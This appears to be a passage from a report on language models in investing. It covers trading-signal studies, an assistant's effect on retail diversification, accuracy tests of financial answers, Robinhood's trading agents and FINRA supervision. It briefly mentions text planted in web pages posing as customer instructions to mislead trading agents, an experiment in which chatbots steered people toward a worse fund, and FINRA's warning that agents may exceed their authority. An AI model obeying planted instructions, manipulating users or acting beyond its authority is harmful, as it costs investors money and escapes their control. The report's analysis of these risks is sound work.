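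These tests still have a subtler problem, which Koijen and Levy call technological look-ahead. Nobody in 2015 could have traded with a modern language model, even one trained only on text from 2015 or earlier. If many investors had owned one, prices would have adjusted and the profit might have disappeared.

Live trading avoids both problems, but each day happens only once, so nobody can repeat the test or add a market crash to it. Short live tests are also very noisy. In *LIVEMACE*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) let five models trade with simulated money for about 30 days in several set-ups. In the four set-ups they compared over time, pairs of models swapped places in the return rankings between 19 and 29 times.

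Tests with simulated money have a further weakness, because their orders can't move the market as large real orders do. *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (2026) describes one such test, which ran for 102 days with real prices and timing.

A profit in a live test may not come from the model. Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Trading Loop*, report that their simulated account gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 14.4%. But the account ran on fixed fallback rules, so the gain isn't evidence that the language models helped. The account also fell further from its peak than the fund did.

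Results with real money are less encouraging. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers 3,505 accounts whose agents traded users' own cryptocurrency for 21 days. The agents showed no ability to predict which way prices would move.

### Signals from 45,964 company filings

A different team, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), reached a more favourable result in *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*. They gave 13 open models the MD&A sections of 45,964 quarterly reports from 2001 to 2024. Each model scored how well the company's shares should do, and the team compared the scores with abnormal returns on the day the market could first react and on the next trading day.

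The measure is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model ranks the companies exactly in order of their returns and 0 if its ranking is unrelated to them. All 13 models scored above zero for the first day when given only the filing text. The best scores, 0.077 for the first day and 0.057 for the next, came when the models also saw how each company's accounts compared with others'. A model with a correlation of 0.057 puts two companies in the right order roughly 52 times out of 100. This small advantage could be valuable to a fund that trades thousands of shares cheaply.

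A trader couldn't have earned all of the first-day return, because it is measured from the previous day's close. For a report published at three in the afternoon, it includes hours of price changes from before anyone could read the report. The next-day return is more relevant to trading, but the study doesn't deduct trading costs.

The study does not separate filings from before and after the models' cut-offs. Masking names and dates for one model, Qwen3-32B, reduced its first-day correlation only from 0.076 to 0.072, but reduced its next-day correlation from 0.039 to 0.028. The signal doesn't depend entirely on names, though the unmasked financial figures could still identify some companies.

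The same models also forecast the next quarter's earnings per share. The strongest had a smaller error than the median analyst about 40% to 43% of the time. The comparison gave the models an advantage because they had read the filing, while the analysts had made their forecasts before it came out. When the team told the models to start from the analysts' average and adjust it, more forecasts fell within the analysts' range, but the forecasts were further from the earnings companies reported.

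### The strongest evidence of prediction

The best case for a real signal comes from Chen and Pu's *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026). From April 2025 to January 2026, they had an unnamed leading American model search the web each night and score every share in the Russell 1000, an index of large American companies. A portfolio bought the 20 highest-scoring shares at the next morning's open and updated its holdings a day later. Chen and Pu collected the scores before the returns existed, so the returns couldn't have been in the model's training data.

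The portfolio gained about 50%, compared with 26% for the index. Its alpha was 18.4 basis points a day, with a 95% range of roughly 4 to 33. Portfolios of the top 10 and top 100 shares also did well, so the result doesn't depend on choosing exactly 20. But the model couldn't identify losers, so its low scores were no reason to sell.

Chen and Pu's paper is a preliminary draft that reports an alpha of 33.4 basis points in its tables but 18.4 in its text. Both figures are positive, but the size of the effect is uncertain until they explain the difference. The regression also covers only 158 trading days. The paper is still good evidence that a model found information not yet reflected in market prices, at least for a few months.

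### Why the results differ

Trading costs explain some of the difference. Chen and Pu replaced an average of 57.4% of their portfolio each day and estimated costs from the very small gap between buying and selling prices. Each replacement takes a sale and a purchase, so at the 5 basis points per trade that Wang assumed, their trading would cost about 5.7 basis points a day. That would leave 12.7 of the 18.4 basis points, and the 95% range would then just include zero. In Wang's earnings test, always buying gains 18.1 basis points, but it loses 1.9 if costs are tripled.

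Many published trading results give too little information for this kind of check. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 18 studies in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* and found that none fully dealt with trading costs, the timing of information or the model's memory. They cite one system whose Sharpe ratio (its return above that of a safe investment, divided by the volatility of its returns) fell from 0.43 to 0.22 after costs.

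A signal's time horizon matters because prices absorb news quickly. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) found that ChatGPT's scores for news headlines predict daily returns, especially for smaller companies and after bad news. A later version of the paper, using headlines from after the model's training cut-off, reports that GPT-4 got the initial market reaction right on about 90% of days. But they describe that reaction as impossible to trade on, so investors can trade only on the smaller movement afterwards.

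Wang's results were probably weaker partly because the 56 companies in that test are large. Thousands of professionals follow them, while fewer people read the news about small companies, so trading signals tend to be stronger for small companies. But small companies' shares usually cost more to trade, which can cancel out the extra return. Chen and Pu's companies were also large, but their model could choose the best 20 out of about 1,000, while Wang's agents had to assess each event as it came.

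Chen and Pu tested their method over nine months in a rising market. They adjusted for market exposure, but the test can't show how the method would do in a crash. Their model may also have been stronger than Wang's, and Lopez-Lira and Tang found that forecasting generally improves with model size. They also found that returns from these strategies fell as more investors used language models, so a signal that worked in 2025 may already be weaker.

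## What retail investors did after adopting an assistant

An assistant can help investors without predicting anything. Many private investors own shares in only a few companies, so a collapse at one of them can cost them a large part of their savings. Finance professors have urged them for decades, with limited success, to buy index funds, which spread money across the companies in an index. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, found that investors moved in that direction after they began asking an AI assistant about their money.

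The investors were customers of Mezzi, an American wealth platform. In November 2024, Mezzi introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini. Customers link their brokerage and retirement accounts to the platform, which passes the portfolio data to the assistant. Baldinger could therefore match about 70,000 questions and answers with what each person owned and traded over several years.

### Questions about shares, answers about funds

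Customers asked about particular securities, how to divide their money, the risk and performance of what they already owned, retirement and taxes. *Your Portfolio on AI* (Gupta, 2026) reports that only 3.5% of the questions were about buying a fund, but 18% of the answers recommended buying one. When the customer didn't name a share, about 90% of the assistant's buy recommendations were for funds. More than half of its recommendations were for one fund, Vanguard's VTI, which covers the whole American stock market. So the assistant wasn't simply agreeing with its users, which had been one of the worries.

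What investors ask the assistant makes a big difference, though. *AI Managed Household Portfolios* (Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan, 2026) collected stock recommendations from several models every day. The resulting portfolios were undiversified, consisted mostly of companies with a lot of media coverage, and showed no statistically significant abnormal returns. According to Altiorem's summary of the paper, some of the prompts asked for a portfolio of shares that would beat a market index, which a fund tracking that index can't do. Plenty of investors do ask about individual companies. HEC Paris describes a study of 1.7 million stock-related questions on a large Chinese AI platform, where people used the model to research listed firms. A platform used mostly by such investors might see a much smaller shift into funds.

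Within ten trading days, Mezzi's customers acted on 36% of the answers that contained a buy recommendation. That figure overstates the assistant's influence, because some customers would have bought the same thing anyway. For example, people who save regularly may buy VTI, a popular fund, every month.

### Comparing early and late starters

To estimate the assistant's own effect, Baldinger used staggered difference-in-differences, which compares investors who start using the assistant early with those who haven't started yet. An invented example shows the calculation for people who start in March and people who start in September. The figures are the share of new purchases that goes into index funds.

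| | January–February | March–August | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started in March | 30% | 42% | +12 points |
| Not started until September | 35% | 39% | +4 points |

Both groups bought more funds, perhaps because share prices had become more volatile. The late starters' 4 points are an estimate of what would have happened without the assistant, so the estimated effect is 12 − 4 = 8 points. "Staggered" means people start in different months, so the researcher repeats the comparison for each starting month and averages the results. Once the September group has started, it can no longer serve as the comparison group, because its purchases may also reflect the assistant's advice.

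In the real data, the effect was 7.6 percentage points, which Gupta puts at about 23% of the earlier average. That implies a rise from roughly 33% to 41% of new purchases. The change appeared in the month people started using an assistant and was still there nine months later. Their overall holdings also shifted, and the funds they bought had lower fees.

The comparison is unreliable if something else changes when a person starts using the assistant. Suppose someone inherits money, resolves to invest it sensibly and opens the assistant to ask how. They might have bought index funds anyway, but the purchase would be counted as an effect of the assistant. Early users showed no separate trend towards funds before they started, which is evidence against a slow drift but doesn't rule out a decision made in the same month. If customers also tend to link their accounts that month, some may be reacting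 to seeing all their holdings in one place.

Early and late adopters could also respond differently to the same news. If early adopters own more technology shares, a fall in that sector would give them more reason than late adopters to diversify, with or without the assistant.

### A change to the assistant's instructions

A second test avoids some of these problems. In December 2025, Mezzi rewrote the standing instructions the model receives with each question, to encourage it to recommend specific investments, and reversed the change in January. The share of answers with an explicit recommendation to buy rose from 18% to 33%, then dropped to 6%. Funds' share of purchases rose by 8 percentage points, then fell by the same amount.

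Customers didn't choose these dates, so a sudden wish to diversify could explain the result only if many people had it in December and lost it in January. Advice seems the more likely cause, although people do rearrange their investments at the end of the tax year. It is a little odd that purchases didn't fall by more than they had risen, since recommendations rose by 15 points and then fell by 27.

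Customers were also more likely to follow answers that discussed their own holdings, but other personal details made no detectable difference. Gupta thinks this explains why a chatbot succeeded where professors had failed, since general advice is easy to ignore. That's plausible, but this part of the evidence is a correlation. The assistant may have had more to say about the portfolios that most obviously needed changing.

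### Return loss

Baldinger also estimated how much buying more index funds benefited investors. Her measure, return loss, is the expected return an investor gives up through poor diversification at a given level of risk. Owning one company's shares exposes the investor to that company's lawsuits and failed products. Investors can avoid most of this risk by spreading their money across many companies, so in standard theory they earn no extra return for bearing it.

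Suppose an index fund has an expected return of 5% a year above cash and a volatility (how much its value swings) of 15%. An investor keeps half of a portfolio in cash and half in three shares, which together have an expected return of 6% above cash and a volatility of 30%.

- Volatility of the whole portfolio: half of 30% = 15%
- Expected return above cash: half of 6% = 3%
- Return loss: 5% − 3% = 2 percentage points

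The investor takes as much risk as someone who holds only the index fund, but should expect to earn two percentage points less a year. If the two volatilities differ, the calculation first combines the fund with cash or borrowing to make them match.

After people started using the assistant, return loss fell by an average of 43 basis points, or $430 a year on a portfolio of $100,000. For the least diversified portfolios, it fell by 101 basis points, or $1,010. In earlier research on automated advisers, cited in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), Rossi and Utkus (2024) also found larger gains among investors who had been less diversified at the start.

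These are expected gains calculated from a model of risk and return, so the $430 is an estimate rather than money investors have received. An investor who passes up a share that then doubles will have a lower return loss but less money than if they had bought it. The measure covers only diversification, so it leaves out taxes and any fee for the assistant, and it doesn't show whether a well-diversified portfolio is too cautious.

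Excessively cautious AI advice may cost investors money. King's Business School reports that nine models and 190 professional advisers chose portfolios for the same ten fictional wealthy clients. Most of the models recommended safer portfolios than the advisers did, and the difference could cost an investor up to £42,000 for every £100,000 invested over 20 years, with little reduction in long-term volatility.

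### Mezzi's customers and everyone else

Mezzi supplied the data with customers' identities removed. Baldinger worked for the company as an unpaid contractor and declares no financial interest in it. Many of the details here come from Gupta's account, and Gupta supervises Baldinger, so he is not an independent judge.

The company has an interest in the results, and its chief executive, Manish Jain, has promoted them. In *Mezzi CEO Says AI Wealth Advice Is Driving Real Investment Decisions* (Prior, 2026), Jain says that about half of members followed recommendations and that their risk-adjusted returns improved by roughly 15%. The claim that half followed recommendations could be consistent with the 36%, because a member who follows one recommendation out of five still counts as a follower. The 15% improvement is not the measure used in the study's headline results.

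None of this is a reason to distrust Baldinger's numbers, but the first published result of this kind may be more favorable than is typical. Companies decide whether to open their records to researchers, and one whose assistant had encouraged customers to gamble would be less likely to open them.

The customers are also unusual. According to Prior, the typical customer is between 40 and 70 and has a net worth of more than $1 million. Some also have a human adviser. They chose a service for managing their wealth and trusted it with their account data, so they may have been unusually willing to listen to its advice. They differ greatly from, for example, a 22-year-old who asks a free chatbot which cryptocurrency to buy.

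Surveys give very different figures for how many people use AI for their finances. Baldinger cites recent surveys in which 54% to 70% of investors had used it for investment information or decisions. The 54% figure comes from an Opinium survey of 836 British retail investors, according to Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026). Research published by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British regulator, found that 16% of consumers currently use AI for personal finance. These results are compatible because many consumers have no investments, and someone who used AI once last year to look up a fund may not be a current user.

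Surveys about the consequences are weaker evidence. In an article on using chatbots to manage money, PBS News (2026) reports a 2025 survey in which 19% of 2,000 American adults said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. Such a loss doesn't show that the advice was bad, since someone could have bought a sensible index fund just before a bad month. The survey's sponsor, Pearl.com, is a professional services platform that may benefit if people distrust chatbots. *Clients with advisors more likely to act on unchecked AI answers* (Almazora, 2026) reports that people who already pay for financial advice, whom one might expect to be safer, were the most likely to act on a chatbot's answer without checking it. That finding comes from a survey by Evergreen.ai, which makes an AI advice app.

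### Advice to buy the worse fund

Mezzi's change of instructions shows that a company can shift its customers' purchases, in this case towards funds, by editing text they never see. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested what happens when the instructions favour a bad product. Participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every outcome. The share of people who chose the better fund rose by more than 20 percentage points when a chatbot promoted it and fell by almost 30 when the chatbot promoted the worse one.

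Evidence Investor reports figures of 64% and 34% for that second case, from an experiment with 3,700 people. Telling participants that a bank provided the chatbot and had a stake in their choice didn't weaken its influence. Human advisers who were paid to promote a fund also swayed people, but less.

An experiment with virtual funds can't show how often real companies would do this, and Mezzi says it has a legal duty to act in its customers' interest. But the danger exists even if the platform is honest. Cailian Press's *An Empirical Study of 70,000 Conversations* (2026, in Chinese) reports Baldinger's own warning that a different model or provider could produce worse results for investors. Gupta suspects that models favour Vanguard because their training data include Reddit, which has a large community of index-fund enthusiasts. If so, fund companies have a reason to fill the web with praise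 for their own products.

### Saturn's 121 questions

In a September 2026 test, the British company Saturn asked 18 models 121 questions about personal finance in Britain, five times each, on topics such as student loans, mortgages, pensions and inheritance tax. Most of the answers were wrong or incomplete, which seems to contradict the good news from Mezzi. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) gives the main results, which exclude one model that its maker had since retired.

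| | Answers that passed |
|---|---|
| All 17 current models | 43% |
| Easiest questions, on general financial knowledge | 54% |
| Hard questions, with several interacting tax rules | 12% |
| Free models | 37% |
| Paid models | 51% |
| Best model, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning | 61% |

An answer passed only if it contained every figure, rule, warning and deadline on Saturn's list. Omissions compound across items, as errors do in memos, so a model that supplied each of six required items 87% of the time would pass only 43% of questions.

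More than half of the failures were omissions. Of all failures, 18.4% lacked a figure, limit or deadline, and 37.1% were incomplete in some other way. Another 6.1% involved invented rules and 2.3% outdated ones. Out of every 100 answers, 43 passed, about 32 left something out, three or four contained an invented rule and one relied on an old rule. The other 20 or so failed in ways that presumably include wrong figures. Calling all 57 failures wrong answers would therefore be too harsh, though omitting a tax deadline can be expensive.

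Saturn sells its technology to more than 750 financial advice firms, which benefit if people conclude that chatbots are unreliable. Saturn also chose the standard. It's hard to say how bad 43% is without a score for human advisers on the same questions, since an adviser answering by email might also leave out a warning.

Which?, a consumer organisation without Saturn's stake in the result, found similar problems. In September 2025 it put 40 questions about money, law, health and consumer rights to six AI tools. All six made repeated factual errors, and Which? cites a wrong annual limit for an ISA, a British tax-free savings account, as an example. Those models are now more than a year old, but Saturn's newer models still made some of the same kinds of mistakes.

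### Why both findings can hold

Suppose a person with most of their savings in one company's shares asks an assistant what to buy next. The assistant recommends a fund that covers the whole market, but gives last year's contribution limit for a tax-free account. This answer would fail under Saturn because the limit is out of date, but it would count as a success in Baldinger's data if the person bought the fund.

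Advice to diversify is useful even when it is imprecise. An investor who moves 30% of a concentrated portfolio into a broad fund gets much of the benefit of moving 40%, and the choice among broad funds hardly matters. Tax advice has to be more precise, because someone who pays in slightly too much or files a day late may owe a penalty. A $2,000 tax mistake would cancel more than four years of the average gain on a $100,000 portfolio.

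The advice to diversify is also the same for nearly everybody, and it appears thousands of times in the models' training data. Taha Choukhmane and colleagues had ordinary people write requests for financial advice and studied the models' answers. MIT Sloan reports that the models consistently recommended saving during working life, investing heavily in diversified share funds and holding less in shares after 45. They did worse at adjusting the advice after a shock such as unemployment. They also recommended that women hold less in shares than men, even when the prompts were otherwise identical. Stanford GSB reports that the advice as a whole would leave women nearly $60,000 poorer than men at retirement.

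Saturn graded answers but didn't observe what anyone did with them. Baldinger tracked behavior, but return loss measures diversification and wouldn't reflect a wrong answer about tax. Mezzi's customers also asked about taxes, and if they followed those answers as readily as they bought funds, some may have lost money that the 43 basis points don't include.

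## Robinhood's trading agents and the step from analysis to order

Mezzi's assistant could recommend a fund, but the customer still had to decide whether to buy it. Robinhood, an American broker with about 29 million customers, now lets an AI agent place the order.

On 27 May 2026, Robinhood began letting customers connect agents they already used, such as Claude or ChatGPT (Robinhood, 2026). On 29 September, it announced Robinhood Agents, which customers set up inside its app by naming the agent, opening a separate account and choosing a model (Robinhood, 2026). *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the model choices were OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

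### What an agent can see and trade

An agent can trade only in its own account, with the money the customer deposits there. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* explains, however, that a connected agent can see all of the customer's Robinhood accounts, including balances, positions and past orders.

This difference limits one of the most sensible uses. Robinhood suggests a long-term investor could have an agent look for concentrated holdings and rebalance them. If those holdings are in the customer's main account, the agent can spot the concentration but can't sell the shares. It can only buy something else with the money in its own account.

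At first, agents could trade only shares. They can now also trade options and cryptocurrency, according to the comparison site Finder. Options give their holder the right to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price until a certain date, and they often expire worthless.

By late September, customers had opened more than 150,000 accounts for agents, and agents were using Robinhood's tools almost 30 million times a day. Most of these uses are probably lookups, though Roberts describes them as transactions. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists ten tools from the early version, and only one places an order. The others do things like fetch prices, show positions or simulate an order.

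### Approvals, limits and stop buttons

Customers approve each trade by the agents in Robinhood's app by default, but can turn approvals off at any time. For connected agents, confirmation depends partly on the customer's instructions, and Robinhood warns that an agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has asked it to act without approval. An approval setting in the broker's software is safer than an instruction to a model because the software can hold back an order even if the model misinterprets the instruction.

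Roberts reports that users can limit how much an agent trades at a time. Robinhood's announcement mentions "limits you set" without giving details. The one firm limit it does describe is the balance of the agent's account. (The spending limit in its May announcement is for a separate credit card that agents can use for shopping.)

A customer can disconnect an outside agent with one tap. Robinhood also plans a feature called Loops, which will let an agent repeat an instruction around the clock. Customers will be able to turn a Loop off at any time. At the end of October, Loops were still "coming soon".

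Pausing a Robinhood agent may not cancel orders it has already submitted. It didn't in an early version that employees tested, according to the undated terms in Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, and automated tasks in that version could run as often as every minute. The customer version may differ, but Robinhood also warns customers that agents' strategies may be hard to stop in real time.

Customers get a notification of each trade and can follow a live activity feed. Robinhood also says its support staff can review what the customer asked for and what the agent did. This review should settle many disputes about whether an agent followed its instructions, but it may not show why the agent bought a share, because an outside agent could have found a wrong figure on the web using tools that Robinhood doesn't run.

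### Who bears a loss

Robinhood's product page, *Put institutional power to work*, tells customers that "you assume all risk for orders placed by your AI agent". PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026) notes that this applies even when approvals are off. The product page also states that Robinhood doesn't control, supervise or audit these "third-party AI agents".

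That description fits an agent the customer brings better than one inside Robinhood's app. The employee terms describe the in-app agent as an outside company's model combined with tools, skills and memory, and Robinhood provides the platform around the model. The disclaimer seems to leave the customer with the loss whether the outside model misreads a filing or one of Robinhood's own tools returns an old price.

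Roberts writes that legal liability is unclear. Robinhood maintains that hosting agents isn't financial advice and compares using one to asking the internet or a friend. But an agent can place orders in the customer's account, which few people would let a friend do. Whether a broker can pass the whole loss on to the customer depends on the broker's legal duties, which a disclaimer doesn't automatically remove.

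### The company's case and its critics

Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, says the company is giving active traders "tools once reserved for hedge funds, big banks, and quant firms". It is easier to accept the more modest argument that an agent can do dull tasks many people put off, such as rebalancing, on schedule. Official access also replaces the workarounds people might otherwise use to connect an agent, and the separate account protects the rest of their money.

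Another Robinhood executive claims that investors are "at a disadvantage" if they don't use the company's service. This claim is much harder to support, because the evidence that AI-generated signals earn returns is mixed. Advisor Perspectives' *Robinhood's AI Agents Won't Help You Beat the Market* (2026) argues that most people who actively trade individual shares lose money or do worse than the market. If so, a tool that makes such trading easier could leave many of them worse off. Mazzilli's *What AI Trading Agents Are Up to on Robinhood* calls the size of any advantage a key question for Robinhood's revenue.

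Politicians have concentrated on responsibility. On 23 June, eight Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator (Orrick, *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities*, 2026). They want to know the legal responsibilities of brokers, AI developers and the agents themselves (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading*, 2026). Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Bill Foster (2026), asked for answers by 31 July and urged the SEC to return to a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in the software that brokers use to interact with investors.

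According to Finder's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?*, the lawmakers argue that brokers could avoid normal investor protections by calling agents third-party tools. Their argument is stronger for the agents Robinhood has since put in its own app, because Robinhood selects the models and supplies the tools.

### One misread growth rate

Suppose a customer wants to buy shares in retailers whose comparable sales grew by more than 5%. The agent reads the Home Depot release discussed earlier and mistakes the 14.1% rise in total sales for the rise in comparable sales. Comparable sales rose by 0.8%, so the agent shouldn't buy.

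If the customer reads the analysis and decides whether to trade, they may notice that 14.1% looks suspiciously high for such a large retailer, and they can easily find the correct figure in the release. They may still miss the error, but no trade happens until they place an order.

The customer sees less when approving an order that the software has prepared. Robinhood's assistant, Cortex, already works this way. It fills in an order ticket, and the trade goes ahead only after the customer confirms it. In its terms, Robinhood tells the customer to review details including the price, quantity, order type and fees. This is a good way to catch an order for $5,000 instead of $500. But the growth rate isn't among those details, so a customer could check every one and still approve a purchase based on a false figure. A broker could reduce this risk by showing the figure, its date and a link to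 its source next to the confirmation button.

If approvals are off, the customer may first learn of the purchase from a notification after the trade. The only remedy then is to sell at the current price.

One mistaken purchase of Home Depot shares probably wouldn't do much harm. The share price already reflects the correct figure, so it is no more likely to be too high than too low, and the customer mainly takes on a risk they didn't want. The harm can be greater if the error leads the agent to buy something riskier, such as an option, or to keep buying. Text planted in a web page can also mislead an agent, for instance by posing as an instruction from the customer.

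### Why a cap on each order isn't enough

Suppose the agent's account holds $10,000 and the customer caps each order at 5%, or $500. If the agent buys $500 of Home Depot shares and they fall 20%, the customer loses $100, or 1% of the account. That may be the worst case the customer had in mind when setting the cap.

But Home Depot's sales figures for the quarter don't change, so if the agent checks the same release every morning and makes the same mistake, it will conclude each time that the condition is met. Unless its instructions tell it to buy only once, it may buy another $500 of shares every day.

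| Orders based on the same error | Money in the share | Loss if the share then falls 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 | $100 |
| 5 | $2,500 | $500 |
| 10 | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| 20 | $10,000 | $2,000 |

Every order is within the cap, yet after 20 trading days the whole account is in one stock. An agent that ran every minute could reach that point in 20 minutes. If the 20 orders bought options that expired worthless, the account would lose all $10,000.

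Capping each order at 5% of the remaining cash slows the agent down but doesn't stop it from putting most of the money into one share. If it starts with $10,000, then after 20 orders at the cap, 0.95^20, or about 36%, of the cash is left. The other $6,415 is in the share, and a 20% fall in the price costs $1,283.

An agent can also lose money by trading back and forth while the share price stays the same. Suppose it buys and sells $500 of a small company's shares, and the gap between the buying and selling prices is 1%. Each round trip costs $5, even with no commission. A normal American trading day lasts 390 minutes, so an agent that placed one order a minute could make 195 round trips and lose $975, almost a tenth of the account.

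Approving each order gives the customer 20 chances to notice the error, but these chances aren't independent. The customer sees the same ticket every morning, without the growth rate, so someone who approved it on Monday will probably approve it on Tuesday. Their overall chance of noticing is therefore lower than the roughly 99% that 20 independent chances of 20% each would give (1 − 0.8^20).

Other limits would help more:

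- A cap on any one holding. At 10% of the account, the agent could put only $1,000 into Home Depot, and a 20% fall would cost $200.
- A cap on total trading per day. At $2,000, the agent could make two round trips in the small company's shares instead of 195.
- An automatic pause once the account has lost a set amount. This works for gradual losses, but a share can close at $100 and open the next morning at $80, and then the pause comes too late.

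Robinhood's announcements and support pages don't describe any of these three. A customer can include them in the agent's instructions, but then the protection depends on the model following them every time. Depositing less money is more reliable, though losses may still exceed the deposit. Robinhood warns that some complex options strategies can lose more than the original investment, and it doesn't say whether agents can use them.

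### When many agents buy the same share

If a tenth of the 150,000 agent accounts each bought $500 of the same share on the same morning, they would spend $7.5 million in total. For a large company whose shares trade for $1 billion a day, that is less than 1% of the day's trading. For a small company with $5 million of trading a day, it is more than the usual total, and the agents could push up the price they pay. Robinhood also plans to offer weekend trading in shares, when fewer other investors may be there to absorb such orders.

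Agents could make the same trade because they copy each other, which economists call herding. Two Federal Reserve economists, Hansen and Lee (2025), tested for this in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* by having language models play a trading game previously used to study herding in people. Players trade one after another, and each gets a private hint about what an asset is worth and can see what earlier players did.

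Copying other players can be a mistake in this kind of game. Suppose the asset is worth either $0 or $100, with equal odds, and each hint is right 70% of the time. The first two players get good hints and buy. The chance that the asset is worth $100 is now 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or 84%, so the price rises to $84. The third player gets a bad hint, which cancels out one of the good ones and leaves a 70% chance. The asset is therefore worth $70 to this player, who should sell at $84. If this player copies the first two and buys, the expected loss is $14.

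Hansen and Lee found that the models relied mostly on their own hints and made more rational decisions than people had. If investors took more advice from such models, there might be fewer bubbles that grow because people copy each other. But the models could be led to herd when they were instructed to maximise profit and following the crowd was the better bet. Following the crowd can be the better bet when the price doesn't yet reflect what earlier trades reveal. Many Robinhood customers will presumably tell their agents to make as much money as possible.

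The game leaves out the risk that agents independently make the same mistake. Its players each get their own hint, whereas real agents may use the same model and data. A thousand agents could misread the same release and all buy Home Depot, even if they ignored each other.

The experiment on summaries suggests that agents reach the same verdict more often when they use the same model, so customers who choose different models are less likely to share a mistake. Robinhood is offering GPT-6 Luna free until the end of the year, which gives customers a reason to choose the same model. Their instructions and holdings will still differ, which should make their orders less alike.

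### Observed effects and feared ones

Mezzi's assistant is an example of concentrated advice, since it recommended one fund, VTI, so often. This probably did little harm, because the fund is very large and diversified. If a model recommended one small company as often, it could move that company's share price.

Central banks and regulators have a more serious worry, that AI could lead many firms to act alike. In *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that more advanced AI trading could lead firms to take similar positions and react in similar ways under stress, which would amplify a shock. It also said AI could make markets more efficient. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from major economies, similarly warned in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (November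 2024) that widespread use of the same models and data could make trading, lending and pricing more correlated.

Both institutions described what could happen, and both wrote before Robinhood let agents trade. They also had mainly financial firms in mind, which probably control far more money than 150,000 retail accounts do. Roberts's scenario, in which agents confer and then all buy or sell the same asset, is hypothetical too.

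The lack of an observed case is only mildly reassuring, because authorities may not have the data to recognise one. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board reported that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI use in finance. Robinhood is better placed to look for correlated trading among its own customers, because it can see which orders come from agents and could count how often many agents buy the same share within an hour.

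## Who must supervise generated analysis under financial rules

Under Robinhood's terms, the customer bears the loss when an agent misreads a filing, but a firm can't use its terms to escape its legal duties. Those duties apply to regulated firms and the people who work for them. Financial regulators don't license language models, so a broker that sends a client a wrong figure is responsible for it, whether an analyst or a model wrote it. If a private investor gets the same wrong figure from a general chatbot, possibly no one is responsible.

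American brokers answer mainly to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body overseen by the SEC. Nearly every firm that trades securities for the American public has to belong to it.

### FINRA's advice on generative AI

Every year FINRA publishes an oversight report on what its examiners have found and what well-run firms do. FINRA (2025) released the 2026 edition in December 2025, with a new section on generative AI. Brokers mostly used the technology to summarise documents and extract information from them. FINRA suggests that firms consider:

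- testing a model's accuracy, reliability, integrity and handling of private data
- storing prompts and outputs
- recording which version of a model they used, and when
- having people review outputs, with regular checks for errors and bias.

Recording the version is important because a supplier can replace the model inside an assistant overnight, and the firm's test results then apply to a product its staff no longer use.

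Stored prompts and outputs don't always show why an analysis is wrong. If an assistant compares a fund's price return with its index's total return, a reviewer can see the sensible question and the wrong answer, but not the tool call that caused the error, which appears only in the full trace. FINRA comes closer to asking for a trace in its advice on agents, which suggests that firms consider how to track an agent's actions and decisions.

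FINRA defines a hallucination as inaccurate or misleading information that a model presents as fact. This definition is broader than the one in *AgenticFinBench* because it includes a wrong price that the model copied correctly from a data feed.

The 2026 edition also contained FINRA's first discussion of the risks of AI agents, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA warned that agents may act without approval or exceed their authority, and that their many steps can be hard to reconstruct. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI* the following month, FINRA executive Ruppert listed six types of agent that brokers were starting to explore, including ones that devise trading strategies and execute trades.

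FINRA states that the report "does not create any new legal or regulatory requirements", and that readers shouldn't infer that its suggested practices are compulsory. Firms still have a practical reason to follow it because FINRA examines them. Goodwin's *FINRA's Annual Guidance Spotlights AI* (2026) calls the report a key signal of where FINRA will direct its resources in the next round of examinations. A broker doesn't break a rule by ignoring the suggestion to keep output logs, but without them it may struggle to show an examiner how it supervises its assistant.

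The next edition came out on 7 December 2026, according to Almazora's *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (2026). A quarter of member firms have now told FINRA they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. The advice on agents has also become more definite. It suggests that firms give agents narrow access to systems, log their activity in detail, establish clear authority to shut them down, and keep them out of systems for trading, payments or changing accounts. A broker that followed the last suggestion strictly couldn't offer trading agents like Robinhood's.

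### The binding rules

FINRA's Rule 3110 requires each broker to have a supervisory system "reasonably designed" for its business. *Regulatory Notice 24-09* (2024) explains that FINRA's rules cover AI tools from other companies, including features embedded in products a firm already uses. A broker whose staff rely on Bloomberg's ASKB therefore can't leave the checking to Bloomberg. If the broker uses another model to review what its staff write, its procedures should address that model's accuracy too.

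A reasonably designed system can still let an error through, so one wrong date doesn't prove a breach. The rule also doesn't specify how many claims a reviewer must check. FINRA has criticised firms for reviewing inadequate samples of their electronic messages, but its report doesn't define an adequate sample. Each firm therefore has to decide how many claims to check, and a small random sample will usually miss a single error.

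Rule 2210 requires communications with the public to be fair and balanced and forbids false or misleading statements, whoever or whatever wrote them. It also forbids omitting a material fact if that makes the text misleading. A broker that sent clients the Home Depot memo could break this rule even if every sales figure were right, because the memo omits the extra week.

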